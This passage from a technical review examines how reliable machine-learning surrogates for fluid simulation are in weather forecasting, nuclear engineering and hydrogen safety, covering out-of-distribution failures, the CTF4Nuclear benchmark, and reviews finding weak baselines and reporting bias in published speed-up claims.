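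Removing the strongest events from the training data tests extrapolation directly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed every state with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which excludes nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states per storm.

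The full and control versions predicted the storms' intensification fairly well but underestimated it. The version that had never trained on strong cyclones predicted pressures barely below 980 hPa, whereas Category 5 storms fall below 970 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the rollout was becoming numerically unstable.

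The usual scores would not have revealed this, because all the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks. A forecaster would have received a plausible prediction of a moderate storm, with no sign that it was wrong.

The network could learn from similar storms elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network still predicted intensification there, and for three of 13 Pacific storms it did as well as the version trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were just as low, probably because different physical processes drive them. This suggests that a surrogate needs examples of the same mechanism, not just the same range of values.

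The experiment used one model, and newer models have trained on the strong storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did in about 90% of cases. The comparison left out 12 other storms because too few forecasts contained a recognisable cyclone. FGN and GenCast both still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average bias stayed below 10%.

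Good average accuracy in predicting cyclone tracks can also hide failures on unusual ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but predicted rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023, less accurately than those models.

### How small disturbances grow

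Tiny errors in the atmosphere's estimated starting state grow rapidly at first, mainly in storm clouds, which limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig tested whether learned models reproduce this growth. They ran six learned models and a physics-based model from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's usual uncertainty. Some learned models showed no rapid early growth. In others the growth came from numerical noise, and for some of these the result changed with the type of processor.

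This matters little for daily forecasts, because today's starting errors are large enough to grow directly at the scale of weather systems. The rapid early growth would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. A learned model would then give a poor estimate of how much further forecasts could improve.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four learned ensembles with their normal spread. At wavelengths of about 400 km, three of them had a realistic spread from the start. The fourth, NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based solver with a network, started with less than a tenth of the right spread, and its spread remained too small. Both studies used a single starting date, 26 June 2021, so neither tested other weather conditions.

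*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing error growth to coarse training data. A network trained on data without the fast, small motions learns their average effect on large weather systems but not the rapid error growth they cause. According to the paper, leaving these motions out of the data also makes the forecasts more accurate.

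Their evidence includes four published versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days, or about nine steps, and tiny errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, early error growth was much closer to that of a physics-based model, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days, or 48 steps. Some of the loss may come simply from adding a new error every hour. In a small system of equations, where the researchers could control what the training data contained, networks trained on complete data also forecast the large scales about seven times worse than those trained on coarse data.

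### What carries over to engineering flows

Coarse data may also be an advantage for other flows, such as the tokamak plasma, where the training data left out most of the fine structure too. But longer steps made the cylinder-wake predictions much worse.

Restarting from observations requires enough measurements to reconstruct the flow. These might be available for a digital twin of a working turbine, but not for an aircraft that exists only as a design. A hybrid solver can restart from its CFD solver's output instead, but this does not correct the simulated flow towards the real one, as the 60 million observations do in weather forecasting.

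Weather models also never have to predict the flow around a new shape. The closest equivalent is predicting a strong storm in an ocean basin where the training data had none. The network could do this only when the training data included similar storms from another basin. For a new type of reactor or aircraft, comparable examples may not exist.

Daily scoring reveals common errors quickly, but rare failures are hard to measure even in weather forecasting. Sun and colleagues found 20 Category 5 storms in six years of global data. If a model predicted all 20 correctly and the storms were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such storms would still be 14%.

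Zhang and colleagues recommend that centres keep running physics-based and learned models in parallel, which lets forecasters compare the two before issuing a warning. An engineer who runs a surrogate instead of the solver cannot make that comparison.

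## Nuclear engineering: surrogates with little data and high stakes

Nuclear engineers have far less data than weather forecasters, and the events they most need to predict, such as accidents, almost never happen. *CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) explains why they still want fast flow models. A digital twin of a reactor has to estimate the state of the whole core continuously, for control, monitoring and predicting how an accident will develop, but a solver that couples the coolant flow to the nuclear reaction takes hours to days. In some new designs it is almost impossible to put sensors inside the core, so the twin also has to infer the conditions there from instruments at the edge.

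Operating reactors provide few usable records, and most of those are proprietary. Next-generation reactors have no full-scale demonstrators, and research groups rarely share detailed simulations in a standard format. New simulations can take a great deal of computing, as they do for other hazardous flows. *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows* (2025) reports about 172,000 core-hours for its first simulation of a fire on a building's facade. Each further case took 18,000 core-hours on average, even when started from the first simulation's flow field.

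### A shared test with hidden answers

CTF4Nuclear is a benchmark for reactor surrogates that covers five systems. Price and colleagues built it because researchers usually choose their own test data and can see the answers, which encourages optimistic reporting. In this benchmark, a referee keeps the test data hidden and posts the scores on a public leaderboard, so nobody can keep retraining a network until it happens to do well.

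| System | Description | Data | What disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molten Salt Fast Reactor | Planned reactor with liquid fuel that circulates | Two-dimensional simulation | Changes in pumping and cooling |
| Heat-pipe microreactor | Small reactor with solid fuel | Simulation | Movement of the control drums |
| Lead–lithium channel | Liquid-metal coolant for fusion reactors | Simulation | Changing magnetic fields |
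| DYNASTY | Test loop in which heating drives the flow | One-dimensional simulation, plus measurements | Changes in heating and cooling |
| TRIGA Mark II | 250 kW research reactor | Three-dimensional simulation | Movement of the control rods |

Each method receives twelve scores:

- Two scores are for forecasting from clean data, over a short and a long period.
- Four involve noisy data. Two of these are for removing the noise from known states and two for forecasting despite it.
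- Four are for forecasting after training on very little data.
- Two are for new parameter values, one inside the training range and one outside it.

A perfect prediction scores 100, a prediction of zero everywhere scores 0, and the lowest possible score is −100. Scores for short forecasts depend on root-mean-square error, while scores for long forecasts depend on spectra, which describe how strongly the fields vary at different scales in space or time. A method can therefore do well on long forecasts without predicting the right state at the right moment. Price and colleagues also plan a task in which a model has to reconstruct every field from a few sensors that measure only one of them.

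The first results cover only the molten-salt reactor. The solver simulates it with more than 20 coupled equations, and the benchmark uses five of the resulting fields: two kinds of power density, the temperature and two velocity components. To make the flow hard to predict, the researchers varied the pump and the cooling in ways they describe as "not strictly physical". The flow reversed at times and oscillated rapidly.

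In the table, the columns for noise and limited data are averages over two or four scores.

| Method | Average of all 12 | Short forecast | Long forecast | Noise removal | Noisy forecasts | Limited data | New values, inside range | New values, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyKoopman | 71.0 | 87 | 31 | 89 | 78 | 78 | 43 | 43 |
| Persistence | 62.7 | 81 | 72 | 0 | 72 | 68 | 94 | 91 |
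| Reservoir computing | 57.2 | 92 | 87 | 99 | 77 | −4 | 86 | 84 |
| SINDy | 55.5 | 75 | 43 | 41 | 43 | 63 | 70 | 56 |
| Optimised DMD | 53.1 | 72 | 41 | 91 | 41 | 56 | 37 | −2 |
| ODE-LSTM | 52.7 | 81 | 61 | 49 | 41 | 55 | 57 | 31 |
| LSTM | 50.1 | 49 | 30 | 97 | 13 | 53 | 59 | 30 |
| Moirai-2 | 47.2 | 85 | 73 | Failed | 69 | 71 | 95 | 93 |
| Neural ODE | 40.3 | 38 | 61 | −7 | 40 | 33 | 94 | 91 |
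| DeepONet | 36.6 | 35 | 34 | 27 | 57 | 42 | 28 | 5 |
| Sundial | 27.4 | 24 | 83 | Failed | 25 | 46 | 95 | 92 |
| Average of training data | −0.5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −5 | 57 | 63 |

(Reservoir computing trains only the output layer of a large random network. SINDy fits equations from a list of candidate terms. A neural ODE learns a rate of change. Moirai-2 and Sundial are general forecasting models, pretrained on many kinds of time series.)

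Two weaker methods averaged 6 and −38, and six others produced no results because they ran out of memory or time. Most of these six were general forecasting models designed for a few variables, whereas each state in this reactor model has around 10,000 values.

### Why a linear method came first

PyKoopman, a software package for Koopman methods, was the only method to beat persistence on the overall average. A Koopman method replaces a nonlinear model with a linear one that has more variables. Suppose that a system has two variables, which change at each step according to

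$$x \to a x, \qquad y \to b y + c x^2 .$$

The square makes the system nonlinear. But if $z = x^2$ becomes a third variable, the rules are $x \to ax$, $y \to by + cz$ and $z \to a^2 z$, which are all linear.

For most flows, no finite list of extra variables makes the equations exactly linear. The user therefore chooses a list of functions $\psi$ of the state $u$ and finds the matrix $K$ that comes closest to satisfying

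$$\psi(u_{n+1}) \approx K\,\psi(u_n)$$

on the training data. Multiplying by $K$ repeatedly gives the forecast. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the simplest version, with no variables beyond the state itself.

Fitting a matrix to a few dominant patterns takes much less data than training a deep network. But each pattern can only grow, decay or oscillate at a fixed rate, so the method suits slow, regular changes much better than chaos. Price and colleagues think the molten-salt data change slowly and regularly. Their RANS solver leaves out the rapid turbulent fluctuations, and the state changes slowly enough for persistence to be a strong baseline.

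### How the scoring affects the ranking

A failed task scores −100, which strongly affects an average of twelve scores. Reservoir computing failed two of the limited-data tasks, and Moirai-2 failed both noise-removal tasks. Noise removal also puts persistence at a disadvantage, because repeating the last state is a poor way to clean up earlier ones. The next table shows the averages without these tasks.

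| Method | All 12 tasks | The 10 forecasting tasks | The 8 forecasting tasks that all four completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyKoopman | 71.0 | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| Persistence | 62.7 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| Reservoir computing | 57.2 | 48.9 | 86.1 |
| Moirai-2 | 47.2 | 76.7 | 78.3 |

PyKoopman's lead over persistence came from noise removal. In forecasting alone, persistence did better, and Moirai-2 was slightly ahead of both. Reservoir computing had the highest average over the eight forecasting tasks that all four completed, although persistence beat it on the new parameter values and on the noisiest data. Leaving out the tasks where reservoir computing failed makes it look more reliable than it is, and an engineer needs a method that works every time. But a single average that included those failures would hide whether a method is usually mediocre or does very well on most tasks and fails on others.

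Of these tests, the two with new parameter values are the closest to real use. PyKoopman scored 43 on them, below the training average's scores of 57 and 63. Three methods beat persistence on both tasks, but by less than three points.

Price and colleagues also tuned each method separately for each task, so a row of the table does not describe one model that an operator could install. This tuning may explain why PyKoopman's score on the long forecast rose from 31 with clean data to 72 with a little noise and 85 with a lot. More noise should not make forecasting easier, and the future to be predicted seems to have been the same in all three cases, because persistence scored 71.8 each time. The choice of settings therefore probably mattered more than the noise did. The paper gives no error bars.

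### A steam generator for a small reactor

*Neural Operator-Based Surrogate Model for CFD* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies water flowing across the steam generator tubes of SMART, a small modular reactor. Vortices behind the tubes can make them vibrate, wear and, in extreme cases, rupture. To predict this, an engineer needs to know the flow's oscillations as well as its average.

The researchers ran 50 two-dimensional simulations at inflow speeds from 0.10 to 0.60 m/s, leaving out 0.40. They used 45 for training and five for validation, then tested the networks at 0.40 and 0.70 m/s. Fifty speeds in that range imply a spacing of 0.01 m/s, so 0.40 m/s lies between two simulated speeds that are each 2.5% away, while 0.70 m/s is 17% above the fastest of the 50.

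One pair of surrogates uses an autoencoder to compress the flow into 256 numbers and a DeepONet to predict how these numbers change over time. The first version predicted only the mean flow. Neural networks learn slow variations more easily than fast ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the DeepONet ten copies of the time input, multiplied by factors from 1 to 500 (nine in the version with a convolutional autoencoder). An oscillation that is rapid in $t$ is slow in $500t$, and the new version reproduced the vortices.

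The Fourier neural operator still predicted only the mean flow. Doubling its Fourier modes hardly helped, perhaps because those modes describe variation in space and the missing oscillations are in time. A multi-scale version did not help either. It multiplied the smooth starting flow, rather than time, by different factors, which by itself adds no fast oscillations to the output.

| Network | Velocity error, 0.4 m/s | Velocity error, 0.7 m/s | Waveform distance, 0.4 m/s | Waveform distance, 0.7 m/s | Pressure-drop error, 0.4 m/s | Pressure-drop error, 0.7 m/s |
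|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepONet, simple autoencoder | 8.7% | 11.7% | 4.8 | 5.2 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| DeepONet, convolutional autoencoder | 8.3% | 11.8% | 6.1 | 5.6 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Fourier neural operator | 7.5% | 7.9% | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Multi-scale Fourier neural operator | 7.4% | 10.4% | 6.5 | 6.0 | 1.8% | 4.2% |

The networks that predicted no vortices had lower velocity errors, as in Winkler and Stoll's cylinder wake. Lee and colleagues also calculated a waveform distance at six points. This measure allows for timing errors by shifting and stretching the predicted and reference signals in time to match them as closely as possible. The DeepONet with the simple autoencoder did best on it, but the one with the convolutional autoencoder did slightly worse than the Fourier neural operator at 0.4 m/s. The measure also rescales every signal to the same strength, so it can't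 show whether a network predicts the right amplitude, which matters for wear.

All four networks predicted the pressure drop, which depends mainly on the mean flow, to within 5% on average. The Fourier neural operator may be good enough for monitoring it.

The snapshots may also be too far apart for a study of vibration. The networks trained on snapshots 0.1 s apart, which can't represent oscillations faster than five per second. A single cylinder of the tubes' diameter in a 0.4 m/s stream sheds vortices about 6.7 times a second (from the usual estimate $f \approx 0.2\,U/D$). Tubes in a bundle may behave differently, but if they shed vortices at a similar rate, the oscillation appears slower in the data than it really is.

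### Prediction "without error accumulation"

Lee and colleagues write that their approach allows "real-time inference without error accumulation". This is true in the narrow sense that the networks predict the whole period in one pass, so errors don't carry over from one time step to the next. The test uses new speeds, but all the training and test simulations cover the same first 10 seconds of the flow, so it does not measure accuracy at later times. When Meyer and colleagues tested a similar network near the end of its training period, the error rose.

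A digital twin has to run for months. To continue past 10 seconds, an operator could use the last predicted state as a new starting state, but the errors could then accumulate as in any other rollout. The networks were also trained only on starting states from the beginning of a simulation, when the flow is still fairly uniform, so a starting state full of vortices would fall outside their training data. Each simulation kept its inflow speed constant, and none included heat transfer, which is the purpose of a steam generator.

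### Getting more from scarce data

Nuclear engineering groups ran both the image-network test by Khanal and colleagues and the heated-cavity study by Baral and colleagues. One remedy for scarce data is to train a network on single cells, as Baral and colleagues did in their hybrid solver. Three consecutive states contain two time steps, so 40,000 cells give 80,000 training examples. However, these examples all describe the same 0.02 seconds of one flow, and the network stayed reliable only because the solver kept supplying new data.

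Engineers can also generate artificial data. The main example concerns critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which vapour coats a hot surface and the water can no longer cool it properly. In a reactor, the reduced cooling can damage the fuel rods. The largest public dataset contains 24,579 measurements from 59 sets of experiments over 60 years, all in vertical, evenly heated tubes.

Alsafadi, Akins and Wu (2025), in *Towards Overcoming Data Scarcity in Nuclear Energy*, trained a diffusion model on these measurements. It generates a value for the critical heat flux from the pressure, flow rate, tube diameter and length, and steam content at the outlet. On a held-out tenth of the data, the generated values were off by 6.9% on average, and 19% of them were off by more than 10%. Averaging 500 generated values for each condition reduced the mean error to 5.9%, but the largest error was still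 114%.

The researchers also checked whether the generated data respected a heat balance. They calculated the outlet steam content from the other generated quantities and compared it with the recorded value. On a scale where 1 means all steam, the two differed by about 0.02 on average, but a few samples were far from consistent, with the largest difference reaching 0.58.

Such data may not add much. Alsafadi and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic samples tend to stay within the ranges of the training data and fill the gaps only slightly. They did not train a prediction model on the samples, so the study does not show whether the extra data improve predictions. An ordinary network trained directly on the same dataset had a mean error of 3.3% in a similar test, about half the generator's.

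### Correcting a formula instead of replacing it

That ordinary network comes from Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*. They built it into a code for reactor cooling, where it replaces one formula while the solver still computes the flow. They also tested hybrids, in which a network corrects the prediction of an established formula. The two formulas, Biasi and Bowring, are older fits to experiments.

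The first test used a random tenth of the public dataset. The second used 224 experiments from the Bennett series, which is not in that dataset.

| Method | Mean error, random tenth | Largest error, random tenth | Mean error, Bennett | Largest error, Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi formula | 20.6% | 4,630% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Bowring formula | 9.0% | 109% | 9.4% | 100% |
| Network alone | 3.3% | 68% | 7.8% | 32% |
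| Biasi plus network | 5.5% | 4,446% | 3.6% | 18% |
| Bowring plus network | 2.9% | 607% | 6.1% | 24% |

(The means leave out the most extreme errors in the first test and predictions of zero in the second. For the Bowring hybrid on the Bennett series, the paper's text gives 7.9% instead of 6.1%.)

The network's mean error more than doubled on the separate series, although every Bennett experiment lay inside the range of the training data. Testing on a random split had probably overstated the network's accuracy on new experiments. Some of the increase may come from the measurements, since the Bennett thermocouples were 8 to 30 cm apart and could not locate the critical point exactly.

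The hybrids have a clear advantage when data are very scarce. Furlong and colleagues cite an earlier study with only nine training points, in which the error was 48% for a network alone and below 6.4% for both hybrids. The hybrids were only slightly more accurate than the formulas by themselves, so nearly all of their accuracy came from the formulas. A hybrid can also retain a formula's worst errors. The Biasi hybrid's largest error was 4,446%, compared with 68% for the network alone. Overestimates are the dangerous errors here because they make the reactor's safety margin look larger than it is.

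### Updating a surrogate in service

Once a plant is running, its own measurements can make up for some of the missing training data. But a surrogate that retrains automatically on every new reading may learn from a faulty sensor or forget how the plant behaved before. In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) tested a more cautious method on a laboratory loop with the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. Their networks use the last 60 seconds of sensor data to predict 77 temperatures, pressures and flow rates for the next 10 seconds. They do not predict whole flow fields.

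Lim and colleagues trained the initial network on 8,410 seconds of normal operation, power reduction and a simulated loss of electrical power. They then tested it on two new sequences. In one, an added heat pipe removed heat by a new route. In the other, power and flow followed a schedule that was not in the training data.

While one network makes the forecasts, others train in the background on old and new data. A new network can replace the current one only if it lowers the average error without making large errors worse or more frequent. In the full version, five language-model agents review the errors at every step and suggest what to train next, but fixed rules determine whether to replace the network.

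| Method | Mean error | Share of forecasts above the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, never updated | 7.06 | 57% |
| Scheduled retraining in the background | 6.96 | 54% |
| Fixed rules | 6.54 | 46% |
| Fixed rules, retraining and five agents | 5.72 | 36% |

(The errors average temperatures, pressures and flow rates in their own units, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.)

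The original network's error was 2.91 on its training data and about 2.4 times as large in the new conditions. The full method removed about a third of this increase, but its average error in the new conditions was still above the warning level of 5. The final networks stayed accurate in the earlier conditions, with an error of 1.96.

The experiment had only two test sequences, each run three times. The full method's improvement over the original network was statistically significant, but the differences among the updating methods may be due to chance. Lim and colleagues do not report a persistence baseline, which could be hard to beat over ten seconds in a loop that heats and cools slowly. The method also needs time to detect an error, train a replacement and test it, and a fast accident might be over before the replacement is ready.

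### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

In other hazardous settings, designers can limit the effects of a wrong forecast. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a warning system for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. CFD simulations take hours, which is too slow for a leak that develops in seconds. The system instead estimates the leak rate with neural networks, then uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, to forecast how the gas will spread.

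The average error in concentration was about 0.018, close to the sensors' precision of 0.01. If these are fractions by volume, the error is still nearly half the 4% at which hydrogen becomes flammable. The data come from releases in an open-ended channel, because Flehmig and colleagues knew of no public data from the relevant space inside a ship.

The operators therefore use the forecast only as advice. A separate shutdown system closes the valves when the sensors detect a flammable concentration, and the forecast can't override it. If the forecast missed a flammable concentration, the operators would have less time to prevent the shutdown, but the system would still close the valves.

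## Literature reviews: how often claimed gains hold up

The speed-up claimed for a surrogate depends heavily on the solver it is compared with. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard numerical method for solving fluid equations. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat the standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning a solver slower than it needed to be.

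### How the review worked

McGreivy and Hakim listed every author they knew in the field and looked through the titles of those authors' articles since 2016. They then checked every article that cited either of two well-known papers, and added the co-authors of each article they included to their list. Keyword searches found nothing new. When the search ended on 1 April 2023, they had 258 authors and 358 candidate articles, of which 82 qualified. Of those 82, 76 claimed to beat a standard method, four reported doing worse and two had mixed results.

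The reviewers included only articles that compared speed or a stand-in for it, such as the number of grid points. They judged each article on its main claim, usually the number given in the abstract, and applied two rules.

The first rule is to compare the network and the solver at equal accuracy or equal run time. Any solver runs faster with fewer iterations or on a coarser mesh, where the speedup can reach orders of magnitude. The solver that generated the training data is usually much more accurate than the network, so comparing only their run times favours the network.

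The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation. Of the 60 articles with weak baselines, 25 broke this rule, and the other 35 broke only the first. Two more articles received a warning and 14 passed. The articles that passed tended to claim smaller speedups, such as factors of 2 or 4.1, while some that failed claimed factors of 10,000 or more.

### Speed-ups against a better solver

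The original paper on the Fourier neural operator claimed that the network was up to 1,000 times faster than conventional solvers. For two-dimensional flow on a 256 × 256 grid, the network took 0.005 s and the solver 2.2 s, a ratio of 440, but the solver's answer was far more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim instead used a discontinuous Galerkin solver, which describes the flow inside each cell by a polynomial, and found that a 7 × 7 mesh gave about the same error as the network. With eight coefficients per cell, this solver needed 392 numbers to describe a field, compared with 65,536 on the original grid. Against this solver, the network was only seven times faster, even though it ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a laptop.

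Preparation time reduces the gain further. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* that the original paper's main application needed 30,000 predictions. Generating data and training took about 12 hours, while the original solver would have needed just over 18 hours in total, so the network made the whole job about 1.5 times faster. A coarse-mesh solver only seven times slower than the network would finish in about 18 minutes, if the coarse mesh was accurate enough for this application.

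Another well-known article met the first rule but not the second. It reported that a solver with learned components simulated two-dimensional turbulence 40 to 80 times faster than a finite-volume solver of equal accuracy. But in a periodic box, a pseudo-spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, is much more efficient. On a graphics processor, it was more than 80 times faster than the finite-volume solver, so the learned solver was slightly slower than the best conventional one. The original researchers found the same when they tried a spectral solver.

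McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten comparisons in all, mostly from highly cited articles. The table shows six of them.

| Learned method and problem | Original claim | Compared with a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Solver with learned components, two-dimensional turbulence | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
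| Learned discretisation, Burgers' equation | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| DeepONet, a substance carried along in one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Network for the Poisson equation, used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The stronger solver beat the learned method in seven of the ten cases. All ten problems were one- or two-dimensional with simple geometry, which suits specialised solvers. One example is a pseudo-spectral solver for a periodic box, which can't simulate the air around a car.

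Some of the speed-ups in earlier sections need the same caution. Winkler and Stoll timed their surrogates against the solver that produced the training data, and the same comparison was used in the plasma study. The plasma data left out most of the fine structure, and the solver would also run faster if it left that structure out. The hybrid that starts Newton's method from a prediction avoids this problem, because the solver has to reach the same residual with or without the prediction.

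### Missing negative results

Weak baselines exaggerate published gains, and reporting biases hide failures. Publication bias means that studies with negative results tend to go unpublished, while outcome reporting bias means that researchers publish a study but leave out or play down its unfavourable results.

McGreivy and Hakim looked for signs of reporting bias. They examined 232 abstracts that reported results, all from articles citing one prominent paper. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. In the main review, some articles gave run times for certain equations but not others. Three compared their method with a weaker solver in the abstract and a stronger one in the body.

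The reviewers also compared the 76 articles with 60 on physics-informed neural networks, which are generally much slower than standard solvers. In 80% of the 76, the abstract mentioned the method's speed or computing requirements relative to a standard solver. Only 8% of the 60 mentioned this in the abstract, and 12% mentioned it anywhere in the article. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that researchers usually highlight a speed advantage but rarely report a disadvantage.

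This contrast overstates the bias because the first group excluded articles on similar methods that did not compare speeds. Researchers working on physics-informed networks may also have seen no need to repeat a well-known weakness. Still, the low figure for the second group means that readers of those articles would seldom learn about the computing time required. McGreivy and Hakim say that their evidence suggests reporting bias but does not prove it.

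They recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before anyone knows the results and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome.

### What the 79% covers

The review excluded RANS and LES, weather, multiphase flow, reduced-order models and physics-informed networks. This would rule out most surrogates for cars and weather, so the share of weak baselines in those fields could be higher or lower than the review found. The search may also have missed articles with few citations.

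Rating the baselines took judgement. McGreivy rated all the articles, and Hakim helped to decide which solvers counted as efficient for each equation. They usually gave an article the benefit of the doubt. They also wrote to every article's authors and received 15 replies about 23 articles. Seven replies expressed agreement with the ratings, six expressed disagreement and two supplied information. The reviewers changed six entries as a result. No independent team has rated the same articles. A weak baseline doesn't prove there was no gain, since the Fourier neural operator was still seven times faster in the fairer comparison.

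McGreivy and Hakim compared speed and did not test reliability on unseen flows. A surrogate could satisfy both rules on its own test data and then fail at a new Reynolds number. A coarse solver has errors too, but it applies the governing equations to every new flow and needs no training data.

### Has practice changed?

In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024) accepted that fair comparison is difficult and called for stronger benchmark problems. His graph-based solver was among the ten that McGreivy and Hakim re-ran.

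Two years later, Huang and colleagues found that no major benchmark suite combined strong conventional solvers, reduced-order models and tests under distribution shift. The choice of suite could also change which network looked best. The Fourier neural operator beat the U-Net on all 11 tasks in one suite, on 43% of the tasks in *CFDBench* and on 20% of those in a third suite.

They also timed the Fourier neural operator on Darcy flow, the slow seepage of a fluid through porous material. On a 512 × 512 grid the network took about 9.5 ms and the conventional solver 437 ms, an apparent speed-up of 46 times. But with 500 training simulations, the network's error was around 1%, and the solver could match that on a 64 × 64 grid in 8.9 ms. At equal accuracy the network was slightly slower. A finer grid made the network's predictions slower but hardly more accurate, because its error depended mainly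 on the amount of training data. (Where the network was faster and its error was below 1%, it still needed more than 30,000 queries to repay its preparation.)

Published accuracy can also be hard to reproduce. When Huang and colleagues re-ran a network for heat conduction and slow viscous flow with its original code, in all but the simplest case its mean squared errors were 1.8 to 40 times larger than reported. However, their own version of the Fourier neural operator had a lower error on Darcy flow than the original paper reported.

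Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, think the literature probably still overstates the success of machine learning. They add that many studies use test flows that are too easy. A common choice is two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow, whose energy spectrum falls with wavenumber $k$ roughly as $k^{-5}$, compared with about $k^{-5/3}$ in three-dimensional turbulence. When eddy size shrinks by a factor of ten, the spectrum drops by a factor of about 100,000 in Kolmogorov flow but only about 46 in three-dimensional turbulence. A network can therefore miss the small eddies of Kolmogorov flow with almost no increase in its average error.

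Neither review counts weak baselines in articles published after April 2023, so it is unknown whether the share has fallen. Among recent studies, Winkler and Stoll included the computation needed to generate training data, and the nuclear benchmark has hidden test answers. But the 2025 study of the automated hybrid for the heated cavity compared a solver on one processor core with a network on a powerful graphics processor.

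### The case for a general flow model

The strongest case for surrogates concerns flows that McGreivy and Hakim did not cover. A seven-by-seven mesh can't resolve the turbulence around an aircraft, so an accurate simulation still takes hours. Ashton and colleagues write that surrogates are faster, and that many work directly from the surface of the shape, so engineers can skip the slow step of meshing the surrounding space. Engineers could then examine far more designs.

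According to Ashton and colleagues, the best surrogates are approaching the accuracy of solvers for particular uses, but generalisation "remains a key question". Most industrial studies have trained surrogates on small datasets, each covering one kind of product and one solver set-up. A foundation model would instead be trained on a wide range of flows, and engineers could then adapt it to a specific task with a little extra data. The table gives the paper's rough estimates of what it would take to build one.

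| Training data | Assumed error | Simulations | Cost of data | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady RANS | 5% | 325,000 | $1.4 million | $0.03 million |
| Time-averaged LES | 3% | 1 million | $51.8 million | $0.7 million |
| LES with successive states | 3% | 200,000 | $10.3 million | $0.4 million |
| LES with successive states, larger model | 1% | 2 million | $103.7 million | $295 million |

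Ashton and colleagues assume that the third model needs one-fifth as many simulations as the second because its network also learns from how the flow develops over time. At their assumed prices, one such LES would cost about $52, so the third model's total of $10.7 million would pay for roughly 206,000 ordinary simulations. That is a lot for one project but could be reasonable for a model that many companies share.

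The number of simulations is an extrapolation. An earlier model called Poseidon had an error of 9% after training on 80,000 samples, and its error fell as $N^{-0.43}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Reducing the error to 3% therefore takes

$$80{,}000 \times 3^{1/0.43} \approx 1 \text{ million samples.}$$

If the exponent were 0.30 instead of 0.43, the same calculation would give about 3.1 million. Poseidon works on regular grids, and Ashton and colleagues themselves consider such models unsuitable for large three-dimensional industrial flows. They say researchers still have to measure the exponents for each type of CFD. They also made a separate estimate of about 2.25 million simulations by counting the geometries and conditions that a universal model should cover.

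These figures describe average error over the kinds of flow in the training data. A broader training set would leave fewer designs outside it, but the paper does not estimate the error on those that remain. It also leaves open whether one universal model would be better than several smaller, specialised ones. Storage is another obstacle, since even heavily reduced data for the LES models would fill 400 terabytes to 4 petabytes. One possible solution is to train the network while the solver is running, without saving all the data. Ashton works for Nvidia, which sells the processors that this plan would need.

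### Fifty simulations or five hundred

A surrogate for a narrow task can be useful with much less data. In *Demystifying the Data Need of ML-surrogates for CFD Simulations*, Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2022) predicted the steady temperature in a car cabin with two mannequins in the front seats. The inputs were sunlight strength, two angles for the sun's position, the outside temperature, and the temperature and flow rate of the vent air. The Siemens researchers simulated all 2,160 combinations of a few set values for each input and trained a small network on 50 to 2,000 of them.

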